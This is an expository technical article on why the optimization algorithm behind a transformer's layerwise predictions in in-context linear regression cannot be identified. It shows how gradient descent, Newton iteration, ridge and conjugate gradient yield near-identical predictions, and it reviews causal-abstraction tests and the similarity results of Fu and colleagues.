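# Non-identifiability of the optimization algorithm behind a transformer's layerwise predictions

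## Regression in a prompt, layerwise predictions and identifiability

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies current language models. When researchers train one on regression problems and read a prediction off each of its layers, the predictions improve from layer to layer, much as the successive estimates of a numerical method do. Several groups have proposed numerical methods that the network might be using, including gradient descent, preconditioned gradient descent and Newton iteration. All of these can closely match the same sequence of predictions. Statisticians would then call the algorithm non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one candidate and more evidence of the same kind does not distinguish between them.

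### The task

In-context learning is the ability of a trained network to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) studies this ability using in-context linear regression, a problem with a known best answer. Each prompt is a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, ending with an x whose y the network has to predict. Each x is a vector of 20 independent, normally distributed random numbers. Each y is the weighted sum wᵀx, where the weight vector w is drawn at random for every prompt, so the network can only infer w from the examples.

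Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, on 64 new prompts per step. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 weights, so least squares, the standard method, has zero error from 20 examples onward. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised training problems cannot explain this accuracy, because the network saw about 32 million weight vectors in training, and even the best of them would leave an error of around 0.2 on a new prompt. The network therefore computes its answer from the examples, but the error figures do not show how.

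### Layers and readouts

At each position in the prompt, a transformer keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers, and every layer adds a correction to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)), where F_ℓ is the computation of layer ℓ. This computation has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The final state is therefore the starting state plus the sum of all the corrections. Because each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it, one can stop after any layer and measure how good a prediction the state already supports.

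Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, did this with a network of the same design. They froze the trained network and fitted a new readout to each layer, a linear function uᵀh + v that turns the hidden state at the final x into a number. The twelve layers give twelve predictions, and the error falls with depth. They then treated the layer number as a step count so that they could compare the network with any iterative solver.

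The idea that layers refine a prediction is older than this experiment and extends beyond regression. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls it the iterative inference hypothesis. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, at every layer of a language model, the change to the hidden state pointed against the gradient of the loss, a direction in which the loss falls, at least 95% of the time. Any sufficiently small step that lowers the loss has this property, so the measurement supports gradual improvement but does not favour gradient descent over other ways of improving.

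A readout also has its own weakness because the researcher adds it to the network. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a transformer trained to compute ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which is one digit of the number N written in base B. Linear readouts recovered the intermediate quantity N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that the network learned a division algorithm, because the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable at initialization. Likewise, a good layerwise prediction shows that a linear function can extract the prediction at that depth, but not that later layers use it.

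Part of this worry does not apply to simplified transformers. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that omit the softmax, the normalising function in ordinary attention. In these networks, one entry of the hidden state holds the negative of the current prediction after every layer, so there is no need to train a readout.

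### The solvers

The examples' x vectors form the rows of a matrix X, and their answers form a vector y. The solvers compared here use these data only through S = XᵀX, which measures how the features vary together, and b = Xᵀy, which measures how each feature varies with the answer. A solver computes a weight vector w from S and b, then predicts wᵀx for a new x.

| Method | Formula | What it does |
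|---|---|---|
| Least squares | w = S⁻¹b | Gives the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples |
| Ridge regression | w = (S + λI)⁻¹b | Penalises large weights, with strength λ, and so shrinks them towards zero |
| Gradient descent | w ← w − η(Sw − b) | Takes a step of size η in the direction in which the error falls fastest |
| Preconditioned gradient descent | w ← w − A(Sw − b) | Multiplies the gradient by a matrix A, the preconditioner, to even out fast and slow directions |
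| Newton iteration | M ← 2M − MSM, then w = Mb | Improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, and multiplies it by b |

Least squares and ridge regression are estimators: each formula fixes the final answer as a function of the data, however one computes it. With fewer examples than features S has no inverse, and least squares uses the pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest weight vector among those that fit best. Ridge never meets this problem. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains in presenting the formula, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, every eigenvalue of S + λI is at least λ, so the inverse always exists. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors along one of its own special directions, the eigenvectors.)

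The other three rows are procedures, and with suitable settings all three approach the least-squares answer, but at different speeds. In a problem with a single feature, S is a number s, and each gradient step multiplies the fraction of the answer still missing by 1 − ηs. Each Newton step squares that fraction, because 1 − s(2m − sm²) = (1 − sm)². If half the answer is missing at the start and ηs is one half, three gradient steps reduce the missing fraction to about 0.06, and three Newton steps reduce it to about 0.004.

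With many features, the eigenvalues of S matter too. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest. According to Fu and colleagues, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε is proportional to κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent and to log κ + log log(1/ε) for Newton iteration. When κ is large, gradient descent reduces the error quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and the slowest direction determines how many steps it needs.

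The preconditioner A is meant to shorten that wait. If A = S⁻¹, a single step from w = 0 reaches the least-squares solution S⁻¹b, so "preconditioned gradient descent" can mean anything from plain gradient descent to an exact solution. It therefore matters what A may depend on. In the construction of Ahn and colleagues, training fixes one matrix per layer, and the network applies the same matrices to every prompt. For a single layer and many examples, the best such matrix approximates the inverse covariance of the distribution of the x vectors. This matrix works well for a typical prompt but cannot adapt to the S of a particular one.

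### Estimator, rate and procedure

The sentence "the transformer does gradient descent" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the network computes a certain estimator, meaning that its final answers agree with those of, say, least squares. Garg and colleagues have evidence of this kind. A stronger claim is that the network converges at a certain rate, meaning that its error shrinks with depth as a solver's error shrinks with steps. The strongest is that the network runs a certain procedure, meaning that its layers hold the solver's intermediate quantities, such as Newton's M, and update them by the solver's rule.

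The rate and the estimator do not identify the procedure that produced them, even though the procedure determines both. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares estimate for a simple regression task in closed form, without iteration. A network trained with a penalty on the size of its weights used this construction. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear", and says that different solvers may yield the same least-squares estimate in one architecture.

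Fu and colleagues claim only that their network approximates "some second-order method", one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and not that it runs Newton iteration specifically. Their claim rests mainly on the rate, and even the rate may hold only over a range of depths. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. At first, adding layers improved precision faster than adding steps improves gradient descent. Between 32 and 64 layers, precision hardly improved, and the mean squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

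Two procedures can agree on every familiar prompt but differ on unfamiliar ones, or after someone edits or retrains the network. The procedure therefore determines behaviour that can't be inferred from the estimator on familiar data alone. When Liu and colleagues made the regression targets ten times larger, the error of a trained 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸, whereas a fixed number of gradient descent steps kept the same order of precision.

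### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameter values. Suppose a regression has two features that are always equal, and the answer is always twice their common value. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all predict perfectly, and more data of this kind can't distinguish them. Data can still determine some properties of a non-identifiable model's parameters. In this example, the weights must sum to 2.

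Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended the term "identifiable" from parameters to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable when exactly one meets the stated standards of validity. Non-identifiability requires incompatible explanations, which address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, yet name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse and a finer description of the same computation are compatible. In small networks trained to compute the logical function XOR, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that met the standards perfectly.

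For transformers trained on regression, the candidate algorithms are regression solvers, and researchers usually judge each solver by how closely its successive predictions match the network's layerwise predictions. This only involves observing the network, so the natural response is to require tests that intervene on its internals.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

In one family of tests, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output and is said to produce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. Once researchers find a circuit with a low error, they try to work out what its parts compute.

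Causal abstraction starts with a candidate algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if a map takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm that have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, builds this map by assigning a separate cluster of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm. The remaining network variables form one cluster that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

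The standard test is the interchange intervention. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a task with four items, w, x, y and z. The correct output is (w = x) = (y = z), which is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm stores whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compares the two results. Both pairs match in the input (A, A, B, B) and neither matches in (A, B, C, D), so the correct output is True for both inputs. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on (A, A, B, B) but replaces its stored result for the first pair, "equal", with the "not equal" from (A, B, C, D). The two stored results now differ, so the algorithm outputs False, which neither input produces by itself.

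The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network. They run it on (A, B, C, D), copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly stores the first comparison, paste it into a run on (A, A, B, B), and check whether the output becomes False. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Swaps can distinguish between algorithms that all solve the task. For example, if an algorithm stores only the identity of the first item, this swap doesn't change its output, because both inputs begin with A. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues found a part of the first layer for which the two-comparison algorithm reached an IIA of 100%. The first-item algorithm stayed at about 52%, roughly chance.

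The part to copy can also be a linear combination of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes p and q. If the first neuron stored only p, copying its value from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would change the output from False to True, but the output stays False. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and restore the rotation, the output becomes True. The algorithm therefore fails the test when we copy single neurons, but passes with an IIA of 100% when we undo the rotation before copying.

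Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the term alignment map for an invertible function that re-expresses each layer's hidden state so that separate blocks of coordinates can stand for the algorithm's variables. An intervention applies the map, replaces a block and applies the inverse. Geiger and colleagues restricted their maps to rotations and searched for the rotation with the highest IIA. The definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction, so the analyst has to decide how complicated a map to allow.

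## One small regression problem solved by four methods

Gradient descent, Newton iteration, ridge regression and conjugate gradient give nearly the same weights on many regression problems, and we can see why without training a network. All four compute the weights from S and b alone. If the iterative methods start from w = 0, the four differ only in how much of the least-squares solution they recover in each direction. On a problem with three directions, 16 steps of gradient descent and 4 Newton iterations give exactly the same weights, and ridge regression with a suitable penalty comes within 5% of them.

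### Spectral filters

Let w* be the least-squares solution, so that Sw* = b. A gradient step of size η turns w into w − η(Sw − b), which equals w − ηS(w − w*). The step therefore multiplies the error w − w* by the matrix I − ηS. The error at the start is −w*, so after j steps

w = (I − (I − ηS)^j) w*.

Because S is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular and the power acts on each separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the estimate after j steps contains the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^j of w*. This fraction, as a function of λ, is the solver's spectral filter. It is 0 at j = 0 and tends to 1 as j grows if η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With small steps, it approaches 1 faster in directions with larger λ.

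Ridge regression also has a filter, although it takes no steps. We write μ for the penalty strength, since λ now stands for an eigenvalue. The ridge weights (S + μI)⁻¹b equal (S + μI)⁻¹Sw*, which contains the fraction λ/(λ + μ) of w* along each eigenvector of S. Where the eigenvalue is zero, both filters give zero, as does the pseudo-inverse.

The description of gradient descent as a filter is older than transformers. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, credit it to a 2007 paper by Yao and colleagues. They trace early stopping to applied mathematicians of the 1970s, who called the same procedure Landweber iteration.

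Gradient descent on this problem is equivalent to summing a truncated Neumann series. The estimate after j gradient steps is η(I + (I − ηS) + … + (I − ηS)^(j−1)) b, which is the first j terms of the Neumann series for the inverse of S, applied to b. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, mention this series as an alternative to Newton iteration that needs less memory but converges more slowly. A network that adds one term of the series per layer makes the same predictions at every depth as a network that takes one gradient step per layer.

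### Newton iteration and gradient descent at 2^k steps

With one feature, each Newton iteration squares the fraction still missing. With many, it squares the residual R = I − MS, which measures how far M is from being an inverse of S:

I − (2M − MSM)S = I − 2MS + MSMS = (I − MS)².

If M starts at αI, then R starts at I − αS, and after k iterations it is I − αS raised to the power 2^k. Since Mb = MSw* = (I − R)w*, the weights are

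w = (I − (I − αS)^(2^k)) w*.

This is the formula for gradient descent with step size α after 2^k steps. The fourth Newton iterate equals the sixteenth iterate of gradient descent, and the tenth equals the 1,024th. The equality is exact for every S and b, so no prompt can distinguish the k-th Newton iterate from the 2^k-th iterate of gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues start from M = αS instead, so the residual begins at I − αS². Gradient descent preconditioned by S, with the update w ← w − αS(Sw − b), multiplies its error by the same matrix at every step. The k-th Newton iterate therefore equals the 2^k-th iterate of this preconditioned method, and the filter is 1 − (1 − αλ²)^(2^k). Because the eigenvalues are squared, a tenfold spread in λ acts like a hundredfold one, which makes the slow directions slower. Starting from αS helps when S has no inverse. In a direction with eigenvalue zero,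 the Newton update reduces to M ← 2M, so M doubles at each iteration if it started at αI but stays at zero if it started at αS. This lets M converge to the pseudo-inverse when it starts at αS.

Fu and colleagues compare Newton iteration with gradient descent by counting powers of S. After k Newton iterations from αS, M contains powers up to 2^(k+1) − 1, whereas the highest power in gradient descent grows linearly with the number of steps. The gap per step is exponential, but gradient descent with S as its preconditioner reaches the same polynomial as Newton iteration after more steps.

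Giannou and colleagues describe a family of iterations in which each step raises the residual to the n-th power. Newton iteration, which squares the residual, is the case n = 2. One step of the fourth-order method is equivalent to two Newton iterations, so two fourth-order steps, four Newton iterations and 16 gradient steps all produce the same weights.

### Ridge as a single preconditioned step

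Starting from w = 0, one preconditioned gradient step of unit size gives Ab, which is the ridge solution when A = (S + μI)⁻¹. A second step with the same A would overshoot the ridge solution. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the fraction of the least-squares solution still missing would fall from μ/(λ + μ) to its square, and further steps would approach least squares.

Newton iteration fits the description at every step. Expanding the update gives

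(2M − MSM)b = Mb − M(SMb − b),

and since w = Mb, this reads w ← w − M(Sw − b). The preconditioner is M itself, which changes from one iteration to the next. If A may depend on the prompt in any way at all, the description excludes nothing. For any weight vector w and any nonzero b, the matrix wbᵀ/(bᵀb) maps b to w, so one preconditioned step can produce any answer whatever.

The claim that a network runs preconditioned gradient descent is therefore informative only to the extent that it restricts A. Ahn and colleagues do restrict it, to fixed matrices. Fu and colleagues point out that no fixed preconditioner works across prompts when each prompt has its own randomly oriented covariance matrix. They also remark that preconditioned gradient descent "still gets a linear rate of convergence", meaning that each step removes a constant proportion of the error. That is true if the preconditioner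 stays the same from step to step and isn't the exact inverse, but not if it improves with each step, as Newton's M does.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that each layer of a transformer without softmax maintains the weights of a linear regression model. With some restrictions on the network, they interpret its updates as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent with momentum. This description covers a wide range of algorithms. The matrices in the updates depend on the layer and the prompt, and one of the algorithms covered, GD++, converges as fast as a second-order method.

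### The numbers

Suppose S has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the step size is 1, and Newton iteration starts from M = I. The table gives the fraction of the least-squares solution that each method recovers in each direction. Its last column adds a fourth direction, with eigenvalue 0.01.

| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 16 steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.149 |
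| Newton iteration, 4 iterations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.149 |
| Ridge, μ = 0.0227 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.815 | 0.306 |
| Ridge, μ = 1/16 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.615 | 0.138 |

The first two rows necessarily agree. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.1, Newton iteration recovers 0.190, 0.344, 0.570 and 0.815 after one to four iterations, the same values as gradient descent after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The third row uses the penalty that makes ridge agree in that direction. Ridge then falls short by 0.022 and 0.043 in the other two original directions, gaps that modest measurement noise would hide.

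Ridge differs from the other methods in the fourth direction, where it recovers about twice as much as gradient descent does. No choice of penalty fixes this. Raising μ to 0.057 would lower ridge's recovery in that direction to 0.149, but would also lower its recovery in the third from 0.815 to 0.636.

How much the methods' predictions differ depends on the prompts. Suppose w* has equal components in all four directions and the variance of new x vectors along each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue, as in the examples. A typical x then has a component along the fourth direction a tenth as large as along the first. The predictions of gradient descent and of ridge with μ = 0.0227 have a correlation of 0.9998, and they typically differ by about 3% of the typical answer. The fourth direction, where the filters differ most, contributes about 15% of the squared difference. But for an x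 that points along the fourth direction, ridge's prediction is twice that of gradient descent.

The starting point of Newton iteration also matters. Starting from M = S instead of M = I, it recovers 0.724 of the third direction after seven iterations and 0.924 after eight, so no whole number of iterations gives 0.815. It recovers less than 0.03 of the fourth direction after either seven or eight iterations. The filters from the two starting points therefore differ more from each other than gradient descent differs from ridge.

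### Conjugate gradient

After j steps from zero, the gradient descent estimate is a linear combination of the vectors b, Sb, ..., S^(j−1)b, with coefficients fixed in advance by the step size. Conjugate gradient uses the same vectors but returns the combination with the smallest squared error on the examples.

The missing fraction after j steps is a polynomial r(λ) of degree at most j, with r(0) = 1. Gradient descent always gives (1 − ηλ)^j. Conjugate gradient gives the polynomial that minimises the sum of λ r(λ)² c² over all directions, where c is the component of w* in each direction, so no other method that combines the same vectors can reach a lower squared error on the examples in the same number of steps.

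In the three-direction problem, the polynomial (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)(1 − 10λ) equals 1 at λ = 0 and vanishes at all three eigenvalues. Conjugate gradient therefore reaches the exact least-squares solution in three steps, whereas gradient descent is still missing 18.5% of the component along the slowest direction after 16 steps. If the three components of w* are equal, conjugate gradient has recovered 0.994, 1.050 and 0.299 of them after two steps. The second value overshoots 1, which gradient descent with step size 1 never does here.

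Between conjugate gradient's second and third steps, the value for the slowest direction jumps from 0.299 to 1.000, so none of its steps resembles the sixteenth gradient step. This is partly because the problem is so small. On a problem with 20 distinct eigenvalues, conjugate gradient can take up to 20 steps, which gives more intermediate estimates that could match a gradient step.

Conjugate gradient's filter depends on the answers y as well as on S, because the sum it minimises includes the components of w*. With fixed settings, gradient descent, Newton iteration and ridge each apply the same filter to every y, so adding two sets of answers for the same X also adds the weight vectors they produce. This is generally not true of conjugate gradient when it is stopped early.

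### Early stopping and ridge

Ridge shrinks the least-squares solution, and so does gradient descent if it is stopped before it converges. Ali and colleagues bound how far apart the results can be. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. If t is the total length of the steps (η times j), the filter of gradient flow is 1 − e^(−λt). They compare it with ridge at μ = 1/t, which for 16 unit steps is the penalty in the last row of the table.

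With x = λt, the ridge filter becomes x/(1 + x), and the comparison rests on two inequalities:

- e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x), so gradient flow never misses more of the solution than ridge does.
- 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x), so gradient flow never recovers over 30% more than ridge does.

The second gap is widest near x = 1.8. The direction with eigenvalue 0.1 has x = 1.6 after 16 steps, so the table shows 0.815 against 0.615 for that direction.

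The expected squared error of the weights in each direction is the sum of a signal part and a noise part. The signal part comes from signal the filter has not yet recovered, and is proportional to the square of the missing fraction. The noise part comes from the answers' noise that passes through the filter, and is proportional to the square of the recovered fraction. The first inequality implies that the signal part is no larger for gradient flow than for ridge, and the second implies that the noise part is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. The total error of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, for any features and any true weights.

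For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove the same bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. When both methods are tuned optimally, gradient flow's error on that average is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two minimum errors differed by 0.4%. Along the whole path, the ratio reached 1.22 when they paired the two methods by setting μ = 1/t, but only 1.005 when they paired weight vectors of equal length, so most of the gap came from the pairing rule.

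An exact relation underlies these bounds. Ali and colleagues show that every iterate of gradient descent solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each direction. In the notation used here, the penalty for a direction with eigenvalue λ is λ/((1 − ηλ)^(−j) − 1), provided the step is small enough. After 16 unit steps, the penalty is below 0.00001 for λ = 0.5, 0.0227 for λ = 0.1 and 0.057 for λ = 0.01, and it approaches 1/16 as λ goes to zero. Ordinary ridge uses the same penalty for all directions, so it can match gradient descent exactly at only one eigenvalue.

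Which method predicts better depends on where the true weights lie. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the true weights have no preferred direction, but added conditions on the features and the noise. They proved that the excess error of gradient descent, meaning its error above the best possible, is always at most a constant times that of ridge if gradient descent is stopped at the right time. The constant may be larger than 1.69.

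The reverse does not hold. In the third row of the table, ridge misses 4.3% of the solution in the direction with eigenvalue 0.5, while gradient descent misses 0.0015%. If the true weights lie mostly in such directions, ridge needs a lower penalty to recover them, which lets in more noise in other directions. Wu and colleagues analyse one class of problems in which the eigenvalues of the covariance fall as 1/i² and the weights are concentrated in the leading directions. With n examples, gradient descent's excess error on these problems falls as n^(−8/9), while ridge's falls no faster than n^(−4/5), even with the best penalty.

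Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, show that when the true weights have no preferred direction, early-stopped gradient descent on the unpenalised error never matches the error of optimally tuned ridge, except in degenerate cases. Gradient descent on the penalised error does approach ridge's error, because it converges to the ridge solution. The estimator that gradient descent computes therefore depends on which error it minimises.

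Gradient descent with momentum comes closer to ridge than plain gradient descent does. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, studied gradient flow with momentum, in which earlier movement carries over into the current step. Its error is at most 1.54 times that of ridge along the path, and between 1 and 1.035 times under optimal tuning. If a network's predictions looked like ridge, momentum would be at least as good a candidate as plain gradient descent.

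The known guarantees are weaker for error functions other than least squares. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares gradient descent with an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, for every smooth convex error function. The weight vectors from the two methods can be up to 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

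### Assumptions behind the coincidence

The identity between Newton iteration and gradient descent holds for any data, but the other near-matches depend on the eigenvalues, the step counts and the limit.

If all eigenvalues of S are equal, each filter is a single number, and every method returns a multiple of w*. A similarity measure that ignores length, such as the cosine, then gives no way to distinguish them. Vladymyrov and colleagues use this for independent features with unit variance. With n examples and noise variance σ², S is close to nI, so the best ridge solution is close to the least-squares solution multiplied by n/(n + σ²).

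The eigenvalues are more spread out in prompts of realistic length than in the three-direction problem, but less than when the fourth direction is added. For 40 examples with 20 independent features, the largest eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law of random-matrix theory.

Fu and colleagues pair each layer of their 12-layer transformer with whichever number of solver steps gives the highest similarity. This procedure, called step matching here, removes differences in speed between solvers. Gradient descent reaches the same similarity after 2^k steps as Newton iteration from αI does after k iterations, so the similarity scores can't be evidence for one method over the other. Any evidence must come from the pattern of matched counts, which is evidence about the rate of convergence. If each layer advances Newton iteration by a fixed number of iterations,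 the matching count for gradient descent grows exponentially with depth.

The late steps can't distinguish gradient descent, Newton iteration and conjugate gradient, because all three converge to the least squares solution, however wide the range of eigenvalues. Ridge reaches that solution only as μ goes to zero. The other three methods can also be modified to converge to the ridge solution. For noisy data, Fu and colleagues ran Newton iteration on S + λI instead of S, where λ is the ridge penalty.

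### Differences in memory, cost and rounding error

Methods with equal filters can still perform different computations. With 20 features, gradient descent carries a weight vector of 20 numbers from step to step. Conjugate gradient carries two more vectors of the same size, the current residual and the search direction. Newton iteration carries the matrix M, which has 400 entries. A direct ridge solution has no sequence of estimates.

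But a network that runs Newton iteration need not store M in one place. Fu and colleagues construct a transformer in which the position of the j-th example holds the vector Mx_j, so the hidden state's width grows only linearly with the number of features. Each iteration takes one layer, and eight more layers set up the computation and read out the answer. Giannou and colleagues' construction spreads M over several positions, one column at each, and needs two attention layers per iteration. Searching a single hidden state for all of M could miss both constructions.

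The methods also differ in how much computation each step takes. With S already computed, a gradient step for 20 features takes 400 multiplications because it multiplies a matrix by a vector. A Newton iteration takes 16,000 because it requires two matrix-matrix multiplications. Sixteen gradient steps take 6,400 multiplications, and the equivalent four Newton iterations take 64,000. Newton iteration needs fewer multiplications in total only from the ninth iteration, which is equivalent to 512 gradient steps. On an ordinary computer, gradient descent would be the more efficient choice here, but a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence.

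Stark and Steinberger compare gradient descent with a direct ridge solution. For n examples and p features, each gradient step computed from X takes on the order of np operations, and the direct solution takes on the order of np · min(n, p). Gradient descent therefore takes fewer operations if it runs for fewer than min(n, p) steps.

Gradient descent and Newton iteration also respond differently to rounding errors. A gradient descent step turns an error e in the weights into (I − ηS)e, which is no larger than e for any step size at which the method converges. A Newton update turns a small error E in M into approximately (I − MS)E + E(I − SM). Both terms are close to zero in directions where the iteration has converged, but each is close to E in directions where it has barely begun to converge, so the error there roughly doubles with each iteration. Two networks with identical layerwise predictions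 could therefore react differently if an experimenter disturbed their hidden states partway through the computation.

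## A 12-layer transformer compared with Newton's method and gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, compared the layers of a trained transformer with the steps of several solvers. They later retitled the paper *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, which refers to a speed of convergence instead of a type of algorithm. Their evidence supports the claim about speed better, because Newton iteration, conjugate gradient and gradient descent all match the network's final predictions with a similarity of about 0.99.

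The network uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. It has 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel). Each prompt contains up to 40 noise-free examples, each with 20 independent features.

### Two measures of similarity

The first measure, error similarity, compares a layer's errors with the solver's. For each prompt, Fu and colleagues record how far the layer's prediction is from the true answer after one example, after two, and so on up to 40. They do the same for the solver, which gives two vectors of 40 errors. The error similarity is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the two sets of errors are proportional.

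The second measure compares weights. A transformer has no explicit weight vector for the regression problem, so Fu and colleagues infer one. They keep the examples fixed, have the network predict y for many new x vectors, and fit a linear function to the predictions. The coefficients of that function are the network's induced weights. The weight similarity is the cosine between the induced weights and the solver's weights, averaged over prompts and over example counts from 1 to 40.

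The weight similarity counts every prompt length equally, whereas the error similarity, a cosine between error vectors, depends mostly on the entries where the errors are large. With noise-free data, least squares makes no error from 20 examples onward, so once the network and the solver have almost converged, the error similarity mainly reflects prompts with fewer than 20 examples. On those prompts, gradient descent, Newton iteration and conjugate gradient all approach the same solution, the smallest weight vector that fits the examples.

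Error similarity can also be high for a layer that has computed almost nothing. Fu and colleagues trained another network on prompts whose features have very unequal variances. Its first layer has an error similarity of 0.990 with a single step of gradient descent, but a weight similarity of only 0.010. This is probably because both predict values close to zero, so their errors are both close to −y and the cosine between them is close to 1.

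Both cosine similarities ignore length, so a solver whose weights are all half as large as the network's would get a perfect weight similarity. Fu and colleagues report that using the ordinary distance between vectors leads to the same observations, so this matters less than the choice between comparing errors and comparing weights.

### Scores after step matching

The table gives the best error similarity from step matching for three layers of the original network, with the matching step counts in brackets. A range of step counts means that their scores are equal to three decimals.

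| Solver | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton iteration | 0.988 (16–19) | 0.993 (20) | 0.994 (21) |
| Conjugate gradient | 0.990 (24–34) | 0.994 (37–40) | 0.994 (36–40) |
| Gradient descent | 0.982 (400–1,000) | 0.986 (900–1,300) | 0.987 (1,250) |

Newton iteration and conjugate gradient are tied at the last layer, and gradient descent scores 0.007 lower. In layers 7 to 9, conjugate gradient scores slightly higher than Newton iteration (0.982 against 0.980 at layer 7).

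With induced weights, the order of gradient descent and Newton iteration is reversed, with gradient descent ahead from layer 6 (0.959 against 0.954) through layer 12 (0.978 against 0.974). Gradient descent, which Fu and colleagues reject, therefore fits the later layers slightly better on the measure that counts all prompt lengths equally. The heatmaps (grids of similarity scores, with a column for each layer and a row for each step count) have no error bars, so differences of a few thousandths are weak evidence in either direction.

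The measures do rule out some methods, such as online gradient descent, which uses each example once, in order, and then discards it. Its error similarity with the transformer is 0.806. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads the prompt one item at a time. Its similarity with online gradient descent is 0.954, higher than with Newton iteration (0.920). The LSTM's predictions fit recent examples better than early ones, as expected of an online method. They also do not improve with depth, since a readout on the first layer does as well as the full ten-layer network. Not every trained network, therefore, improves gradually across its layers.

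### The argument from rate

Fu and colleagues base their case on how the matching step counts grow with depth rather than on how high the scores are, since they acknowledge that gradient descent has comparable scores at later layers. The best-matching Newton counts for layers 5, 6 and 7 are 8, 10 and 14, followed by 16–19 for layer 8 and 20 for layer 9. After that the count stays near 21, because both the network and the solver have almost reached the least-squares solution. They describe the growth between layers 3 and 9 as linear, at about three Newton iterations per layer, and find that the count for gradient descent grows exponentially.

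The inference from these trends has three steps:

1. On a well-conditioned problem, reaching an error ε takes on the order of log log(1/ε) Newton iterations or log(1/ε) gradient steps.
2. If each layer is worth a constant number of Newton iterations, the network's error must fall with depth at Newton's rate.
3. Known lower bounds imply that no method using only gradients can do significantly better than log(1/ε), so the network must use information about curvature.

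In a presentation of the work, Fu and colleagues summarise the result as one transformer layer being worth about three Newton steps.

This is a strong argument against the specific hypothesis that each layer performs one step of plain gradient descent. Twelve such steps would give predictions far from those of the network's last layer. Fu and colleagues also trained a version with a single attention head per layer. Even 50 gradient steps reach an error similarity of only 0.939 with that version's last layer, compared with 0.986 after 1,000 steps.

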